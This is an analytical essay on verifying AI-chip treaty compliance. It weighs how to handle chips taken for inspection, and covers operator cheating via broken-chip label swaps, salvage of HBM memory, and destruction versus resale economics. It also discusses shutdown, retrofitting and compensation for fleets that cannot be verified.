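An operator could cheat by handing over a dummy or dead chip for destruction and keeping the working one. Attestation exposes this if the chip is supposed to work, but a chip reported as broken isn't expected to respond to an attestation request. The operator could therefore swap the labels on a broken chip and a working one, collect the price for a broken chip and secretly use the working one. For this reason, broken chips need closer examination than working ones. Inspectors could X-ray them, compare them with the manufacturer's images and ask to see fault reports from before the failure.

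Claims of accidents create the same opportunity. Under the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems*, a country had 48 hours to notify the other side if it lost an item or accidentally destroyed one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is stricter in one respect, because it treats broken, defective and surplus chips as working until the coalition's technical body has certified their destruction. An operator therefore gains nothing by merely declaring a chip broken or destroyed.

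The draft also bans destroying chips without oversight. An operator that had trained a forbidden model would have good reason to shred the chips that held the fingerprints.

The verifier might also want to destroy evidence. If its laboratory had damaged a chip or planted an implant in it, shredding the chip would remove the proof. The rules should therefore set a waiting period of perhaps 30 days before destruction, during which the operator could demand an independent examination. Chips that are evidence in a dispute should stay in joint custody until the dispute ends.

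### The memory is worth stealing

AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor in the same package. In late 2026, brokers quoted about $4,000 for one stack of HBM3E, a recent type, according to IBTimes UK's *Smugglers Reportedly Pair $4,000 AI Memory With Cheap Server Chips*. A year earlier, a stack had cost a few hundred dollars. An AI chip needs six to eight stacks, so its memory alone could be worth $24,000 to $32,000.

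Those are black-market prices, and the stacks are difficult to remove because too much heat can warp or crack them. Many fail, according to TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors*. Even so, 299 chips with eight stacks each would contain about $9.6 million of memory at that price, and a thief who ruined half of it would still have $4.8 million. Shredding the chips costs about $30,000 in the example above, so a dishonest contractor could earn far more from the memory than from the fee. The H100 has an older type of memory that would probably sell for less.

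People already salvage less valuable memory. The research firm TrendForce estimates that 3% to 4% of smartphones contain memory taken from older devices and expects 7% to 9% in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage spurs smartphone makers to melt used memory off old devices*. Meta builds servers in which about a quarter of the memory comes from decommissioned machines, as BGR's *Meta Is Taking On The RAM Crisis* reports. In the spring, someone recovered 72 server memory modules worth more than $20,000 from the recycling bin of a company that had written them off as worthless, according to *Şirket çöplüğünden servet çıktı* in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü.

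Salvaged memory could also weaken the agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes monitoring AI chip production from the making of the memory onwards, partly because only two or three companies dominate the HBM market. Memory stacks salvaged from destroyed chips would bypass that monitoring and could go into unregistered accelerators.

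A laboratory can delayer a chip by grinding down the processor without touching the memory beside it, so a chip that everyone regards as destroyed may still have six or eight working memory stacks. The certificate should state how many remain.

The draft would allow salvage if the technical body approves it. Witnesses could watch a contractor remove the stacks and send them to a monitored chip factory. Reusing the stacks would recover some of the money and ease the shortage, but only if the factory accepted used parts that inspectors had handled, so a compensation fund shouldn't count on this income.

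### What destruction does to the total number of chips

Reselling a chip moves it to another owner and leaves the total number of chips unchanged, while destroying it reduces the total by one. Even if the operator gets a replacement, destruction leaves one fewer chip than resale. The table shows a fleet of 100,000 chips from which inspectors permanently take 299, and assumes that any replacements are newly made.

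| What happens | Operator's chips | Resold chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the inspection | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Destroyed, no replacement | 99,701 | 0 | 99,701 |
| Resold, no replacement | 99,701 | 299 | 100,000 |
| Destroyed and replaced | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Resold and replaced | 100,000 | 299 | 100,299 |

Without a cap on chips, destroying the inspected ones would have little effect. Destroying all 154,000 chips from a worldwide search for runs of 10^25 operations would remove 0.8% of a stock of 20 million. At the 2025 growth rate, the world would replace them in less than three days.

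Whether inspected chips are destroyed or resold matters a lot if a country's total number of chips is capped. A country that was allowed 100,000 chips and already had them could replace destroyed chips one for one. Resold chips would still count toward the cap if the buyer was in the same country, so the inspected operator could not replace them unless another owner retired some chips.

Under a cap on chip production, replacing destroyed chips would use up part of a country's allowance. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include such a cap. One of them, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would set it high enough to replace ageing chips and allow modest growth. Suppose a country with one million chips could add 20,000 a year. A verifier looking for runs of 10^25 operations would take about 7,700 chips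 a year there. If it destroyed them all, replacing them would use up 39% of the country's allowance.

The treaty should therefore let a country make or import one extra chip for each chip certified as destroyed. The operator should not have to wait for the certificate, because it would be short of chips during the 30-day waiting period. A chip locked in joint custody could count as destroyed for this purpose. The cap should also measure computing power, because replacing 299 H100s with 299 B200s would roughly double the computing power of that part of the fleet.

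Destroying inspected chips without replacing them would favour the country with more chips. Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If two rivals each destroyed 3,100 of the other's chips a year, a country with two million would lose 0.16% of its stock and one with 15 million would lose 0.02%. Both losses are small, but they would recur every year.

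### Paying the operator is a separate decision

An operator that has received a replacement, or the full second-hand price, has no financial reason to care whether its old chip goes to a university or is destroyed. Disposal mainly matters to the payer, who may want the resale income, and to the governments that rely on the registry. The treaty can therefore set the operator's payment first and let the disposal rules change as prices and smuggling change.

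An operator has an interest in what happens to a chip if the payment for it is too low. One that received only the $15,000 book value for an H100 worth $27,500 could reasonably ask for a share of the resale price. Some operators would also prefer destruction because they would not have to worry about leftover data.

Chipmakers gain from destruction because they sell more new chips, so they should not decide which chips are beyond repair. Destruction also removes the verifier's incentive to take more chips than it needs, because it gets no income from destroyed chips. But it increases the net cost to the payer. Compensating an operator for 299 H100s at $27,500 each costs $8.2 million, and reselling them for a net $10,000 each would reduce that to $5.2 million.

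### When does reselling beat destroying?

Reselling is better if the money it brings in exceeds the expected harm from chips that disappear:

R + D > p × H

Here R is the net income from selling one chip, D is the cost of destroying it, p is the chance that a resold chip is diverted, and H is the harm that one diverted chip causes. Reselling a chip earns the payer R and saves D, so destroying it is worth the cost only when H is above the break-even harm, (R + D) / p.

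Suppose a chip sells for a net $10,000, destroying it costs $100, and 5% of resold chips are diverted. Destroying a chip then costs $10,100 more than reselling it, so the break-even harm is $10,100 / 0.05, or $202,000 per diverted chip. If governments think a diverted chip does more harm than that, they should destroy the inspected chips. All three inputs are illustrative. The next table varies the net resale price and the diversion rate, and keeps the cost of destruction at $100.

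| Illustrative case | Net income per chip | Chance of diversion | Break-even harm per chip | Gain from not destroying 299 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | $10,000 | 5% | $202,000 | $3.0 million |
| Unopened H100 sold at a 30% discount | $19,250 | 5% | $387,000 | $5.8 million |
| Chip whose package a laboratory has opened | $5,000 | 10% | $51,000 | $1.5 million |
| Any chip during a glut | $2,000 | 5% | $42,000 | $0.6 million |
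| H100 rented out for two years from a watched data centre | $10,400 | 0.5% | $2.1 million | $3.1 million |

The break-even harm depends most on the chance of diversion, which nobody has measured for inspected chips. Cutting that chance from 5% to 0.5% raises the break-even harm tenfold. The cost of destruction has little effect. Even at $2,000 a chip, the break-even harm in the starting example is $240,000. As the last row shows, using the chips in a watched data centre is usually better than selling or shredding them, because it earns about as much as a low-priced sale and few chips should be diverted.

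Harm is the hardest number to estimate. One approach is to divide the harm from a complete hidden training run by the number of chips the run needs. A run of 10^25 operations needs 314 H100s for a year, so a break-even harm of $202,000 a chip equals about $63 million for the whole run. A run the size of Grok 4 needs about 15,900 H100s for a year, which brings the break-even harm to about $3.2 billion.

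*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban runs above 10^24 operations. By its estimate, 16 H100s would need two years for such a run, so 32 could finish it in one. The break-even harm would then be about $6.5 million a run. A government willing to sign that treaty would surely put the harm higher, and would want to destroy any chip it couldn't monitor.

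Dividing the harm equally among the chips overstates the danger when few of them leak. A worldwide search for runs the size of Grok 4 takes about 3,100 chips a year. If 5% of them disappeared, a smuggler who got every missing chip would still need about a century to collect enough for one run. With a limit of 10^25, about 7,700 chips would disappear each year, enough for 24 runs. At that limit, destroying all the sampled chips would cost about $1.6 billion a year in lost income and shredding.

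The calculation also assumes that the diverted chip adds to what smugglers could get anyway. If they could buy a similar chip through another route, destroying the inspected one would hardly change the number of hidden runs. While smugglers are bringing hundreds of thousands of chips a year into China, one more does almost no harm. That harm rises as governments close the other routes, so the case for destruction gets stronger as the rest of the agreement starts to work.

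Two other costs need care to avoid counting them wrongly:

- **Lost computing power.** During a shortage, a destroyed chip could have served somebody who now has to wait months for another. Most of that loss is already in the resale price, because buyers pay for the computing they expect to get. Adding the rent the chip would have earned would count it twice.
- **Harm from implants.** A buyer's offer leaves out the risk to its customers. If each resold chip had a one in 10,000 chance of causing $10 million of damage to other people, that would add $1,000 a chip to the cost of reselling. The break-even harm in the starting example would fall from $202,000 to $182,000.

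Destroying a working chip also wastes the materials and factory time that went into it. Recyclers can recover some of the metal from the fragments, but making a replacement uses production capacity that could have served another buyer.

Chips that a laboratory has delayered or badly damaged have almost no resale value beyond their memory, so deciding whether to destroy them takes little calculation. A working chip should go to a watched data centre if there is room. If there isn't, the payer should destroy the chip when the limit is low, and can sell it when the limit is high, under the conditions described earlier.

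### Fleets that cannot be verified

A verifier might find that it cannot trust any chip of a certain model, for example because researchers have broken its security features. The decision would then cover the whole fleet rather than 299 chips, and replacing the world's 2025 stock could cost up to $600 billion.

For such fleets, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* falls back on the supervised shutdown mentioned earlier and does not recommend destruction. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown reliable as a last resort, because the power to a whole facility can be cut from one point. The owner keeps the hardware and can use it again if verification improves.

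The draft also includes milder measures. The technical body could limit how fast chips exchange data, or how many operations they perform, so that they could answer users' questions but not train large models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical inspections can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet, so poorly secured chips need not stay switched off if inspectors and cameras can watch them.

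The main argument the draft gives for destroying all AI chips is that other countries would have more time to react if one broke the agreement. A country starting again without chips or chip factories might need a decade or more to build what it needed. The draft still favours monitoring, on the grounds that tracking should work and that destroying the chips would deprive people of the benefits of existing AI. The exception is a country that leaves the agreement, which would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over its larger groups of chips or make them permanently inoperable.

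### Recalling chips and adding new hardware

Governments could also recall chips and fit them with better security. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a proposed secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip in a protective enclosure. It could prove what the chip had been doing, or stop it from breaking agreed rules. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose a census of existing chips based on manufacturers' records. They hope governments could then recall and retrofit some of those chips. Any device that failed would go to a trusted facility for destruction.

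The main problem is the time needed to develop and install secure on-chip mechanisms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* considers two to five years more realistic for such mechanisms in general, and adds one or two years for retrofitting chips that inspectors are already tracking. A fleet switched off today might therefore stay off for three to seven years, by which time many of its chips would be obsolete.

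Retrofitting chips would probably still be cheaper than replacing them. Aarne and Petrie use an extra cost of 5% to 10% as an example for new devices. At the same share of a $30,000 chip's price, retrofitting would cost $1,500 to $3,000 a chip, or $30 billion to $60 billion for 20 million chips. Fitting new hardware to a finished chip could easily cost more.

A recall also revives the operator's fear of implants, now for every chip it owns. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs each supply a security processor for the device, which would lock itself if the two processors disagreed. They would also test about one finished device in a thousand, which would give a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. This would protect well against mass tampering but not against a single altered chip, which inspectors would have only a 0.1% chance of picking.

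One version of the enclosure would add a further cost, because it would destroy the chip if it detected tampering and some alarms would be false. If false alarms destroyed one chip in a thousand, a retrofitted stock of 20 million would lose 20,000 chips a year, worth $550 million at $27,500 each. Operators that had done nothing wrong would need compensation for these chips, just as they would for chips that inspectors took.

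### What owners of unverifiable fleets would receive

The proposals say little about payment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that governments could buy chips outright, or offer owners cheap electricity if they move their chips into monitored buildings. Owners who move their chips could keep legal ownership and use them remotely. According to the draft, these payments would probably help most with groups of about 16 to 100 chips, which are hard to find by other means. It also mentions the Fifth Amendment as a possible way for the US government to take chips and pay for them. But its article on switching chips off does not provide for payment. Aarne and Petrie discuss recalls without mentioning payment.

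At the October rent of $2.74 an hour and 80% use, an H100 brings in about $19,200 a year. If switching it off saved the owner $2 an hour in running costs, the owner would lose about $5,200 a year. For 100,000 chips, the annual loss would be between $520 million and $1.9 billion, depending on how much of the running cost the owner could avoid. Over several years, buying the chips at the start could cost a government less than covering these losses, especially if the chips were already old.

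Compensation for a shutdown should depend on whose fault it is. If a chipmaker sold hardware with security that did not work as promised, it should pay for at least part of the retrofit. If governments simply adopted a stricter standard, they should pay the owners a yearly sum for idle chips or offer to buy them. An owner that refused a reasonable inspection should get nothing while its chips are off.

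Under the draft, the members of the executive council, at first only the United States and China, would fund the regular budget. Contributions meant for inspectors' salaries could not cover a shutdown on this scale, and even a levy on new chips would take years to raise the money. Each government would probably have to pay its own companies, as the US government did with Huawei equipment. A company whose government left the agreement would also have to claim from that government, since the other members would have no reason to pay for its lost chips.
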